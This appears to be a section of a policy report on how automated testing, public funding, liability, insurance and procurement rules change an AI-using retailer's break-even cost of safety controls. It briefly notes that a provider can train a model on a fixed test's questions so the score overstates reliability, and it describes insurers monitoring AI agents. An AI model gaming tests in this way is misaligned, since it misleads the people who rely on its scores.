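Automated testing, public money, insurance and purchasing rules can each change the appliance retailer's costs or savings. The table starts from the retailer's original fixed costs of $200,000, checking costs of $0.02 per reply and savings of $0.07 per reply.

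| Change | Fixed cost after help | Saving per reply, d | Break-even scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $0.07 | 4 million replies |
| Automated testing halves the fixed cost | $100,000 | $0.07 | 2 million |
| The same, but the controls catch half as many mistakes | $100,000 | $0.035 | 6.7 million |
| A public grant pays a quarter of the fixed cost | $150,000 | $0.07 | 3 million |
| An insurer takes $100,000 off the premium | $100,000 | $0.07 | 2 million |
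| A contract that requires controls brings $120,000 in profit | $80,000 | $0.07 | 1.6 million |

### Automated testing

Automation can reduce both the fixed cost of testing and the per-use cost of review. The savings may be largest after a system changes. If automated tests showed that only one of the year's four updates had changed anything important, the firm would pay for the tests and one €23,000 outside assessment, rather than four assessments.

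Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside assessors use automated measurements to detect changes instead of relying on providers to report them. One early tool, stampr-AI, looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the same interface that customers use. A customer can use it to learn that the model has changed, but not whether the change affects the customer's own use.

Automated tests are also easy to trust too much. A provider can train its model on the questions in a fixed test, and the score will then rise faster than the model's real reliability. Even without such training, a test gives only a lower limit on how badly the system can fail, because the worst failure may be one that nobody thought to test for. This matters for cost as well as safety. In the retailer's table, automation that halves the fixed cost but catches half as many mistakes raises the break-even scale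 from 4 million replies to 6.7 million.

### Public money and shared test facilities

Governments already pay for some testing. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An international network of ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, coordinates such work. These bodies spare developers part of the cost of specialized tests, but Brundage and colleagues note that access still depends on the developers' cooperation. Government testers also often focus on national security, so their results won't help the retailer find wrong part numbers.

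Help for ordinary firms would look more like the public support centers modeled by Pellegrino and colleagues, which reduced a mid-sized EU provider's forecast compliance cost by about a quarter. Nobody has measured whether real centers save this much, and a busy center could delay product launches.

A grant can also go to firms that don't need it. Suppose customers bear half the harm from the retailer's mistakes, so that d is $0.035. At 8 million replies, the retailer would lose $80,000 by buying controls, although society would gain $200,000. A grant of $80,000 would cover that loss. But a retailer with 20 million replies would take the same grant for controls it would have bought anyway, and one with 1 million replies would still find controls too expensive. The grant changes the decision only for firms with between 8 million and 13.3 million replies.

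Public money is easier to justify for safety research that any firm can use. Making a company pay for the harm it causes gives it no reason to fund research that mostly benefits its competitors. One contributor to the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks liability should be central to AI governance, accepts that liability alone cannot solve this problem.

### Liability

Liability raises d by making the firm pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. If the retailer's customers could recover their half of the losses at little cost, d would return to $0.07 and the break-even scale would fall from 13.3 million replies to 4 million.

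In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes neither safety spending nor profits, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. This result depends on the companies being able to bargain, so which of them is liable might matter more when the provider sells at a fixed list price. Adding new liability gives the companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also lowers their profits, which reduces AI use and with it the reason to spend on safety. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

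Lawmakers have recently made limited use of liability. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. The directive was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's SB 53 doesn't focus on liability for harm and caps its financial penalties. The cap is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

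### Insurance

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. The retailer's 1-in-200 yearly risk of a $20 million lawsuit adds $0.05 to d at 2 million replies. If the retailer buys full cover for a flat $100,000 a year, it pays the same with or without controls, so the $0.05 drops out of d. If the insurer waives that premium for firms with good controls, the incentive returns.

Insurance can even strengthen the incentive to adopt controls for a firm that is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. Removing the same lawsuit risk saves a company with $2 million in assets only $10,000 a year. If the law required the company to insure against the full $20 million, the premium would have to reflect the whole risk, and controls could save it $100,000 a year. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where insurers'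 efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Without liability, the company has little to insure. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) criticized a draft report by a California working group on AI policy for suggesting that insurance would work without liability.

Insurers must also recognize good controls, which they have struggled to do in computer security. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that in 2012 US officials hoped insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. Most insurers instead set prices by revenue and industry and relied on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if some of its old accounts lack it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have similar trouble,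 because there is little data on losses and testing each customer's system is expensive.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues the opposite, that insurers' questionnaires and discounts improved security. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be partly right, because an insurer can refuse customers who lack a basic, well-understood control without being able to price small differences among the rest. For AI, firms and insurers don't yet agree on what the basic controls are.

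Data on AI losses may also be least useful for insuring deployers, who make up most of the customers. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. An insurer could use the study to estimate the risk of a copyright suit against a model developer, but not how much the retailer's second check is worth.

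Many insurers are excluding AI from coverage instead of pricing the risk. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard clauses that let US insurers remove generative AI from parts of general liability policies. Insurers had increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these clauses, but by July nobody knew how many would use them. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading and that most brokers' clients haven't checked their policies.

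An exclusion leaves the firm to pay for its own accidents, which should raise d. But a retailer that wrongly believes it is insured will act as if d were low, and one that knows it is uninsured may give up AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is concerned about the effect on adoption.

Some newer companies sell controls and insurance together. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would see records of what the agents did, which are more informative than a questionnaire. It would also lose money if its monitoring failed.

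The strongest precedent for insurance that improves safety comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. The insurer covers only institute members, and the inspections affect their premiums. Skeptics point out that Three Mile Island's owners already had liability insurance when the accident happened. Trout thinks mutual insurers are better at making competitors watch one another, and proposes requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual.

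Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in such requirements, although it did not fund the research. The proposal also wouldn't help most deployers. Trout finds that insurers can do much less to improve safety when the risks are small or come from faulty products, as with the retailer's wrong part numbers, because firms already face pressure from customers and liability.

### Buyers who require assurance

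A buyer can make controls profitable by refusing to sign without them, as the $120,000 contract does for the retailer. The buyer pays part of the cost through the price, and the supplier can then offer the same assurance to its other customers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the advanced AI they buy, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defense. They also want governments to require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The US government's FedRAMP program already has a similar audit requirement for cloud computing, and a provider can pass one security assessment that many agencies then reuse. The audit requirement for AI remains a proposal, and the best evidence that such requirements pay off for suppliers comes from older certificates such as ISO 9001.

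Buyers can also raise costs if each wants something different. Suppose a small vendor has 20 customers and spends $3,000 a year answering each one's security questionnaire. That comes to $60,000 a year, and none of the work makes its product safer. One report that all 20 accept might cost $25,000. A common standard helps small vendors most, because a large vendor can spread the cost of 20 questionnaires over more sales.

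But a common standard can turn into a checklist. Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about financial auditors who ticked boxes and risked missing larger problems. Suppose one hiring-tool vendor pays $20,000 to test whether its rankings are biased, and another pays $2,000 for a certificate based on its own answers to a form. If a buyer accepts either, the first vendor has spent $18,000 more for the same contract and will probably choose the certificate next year. The buyer can prevent this by specifying which tests it requires and asking to see the results.
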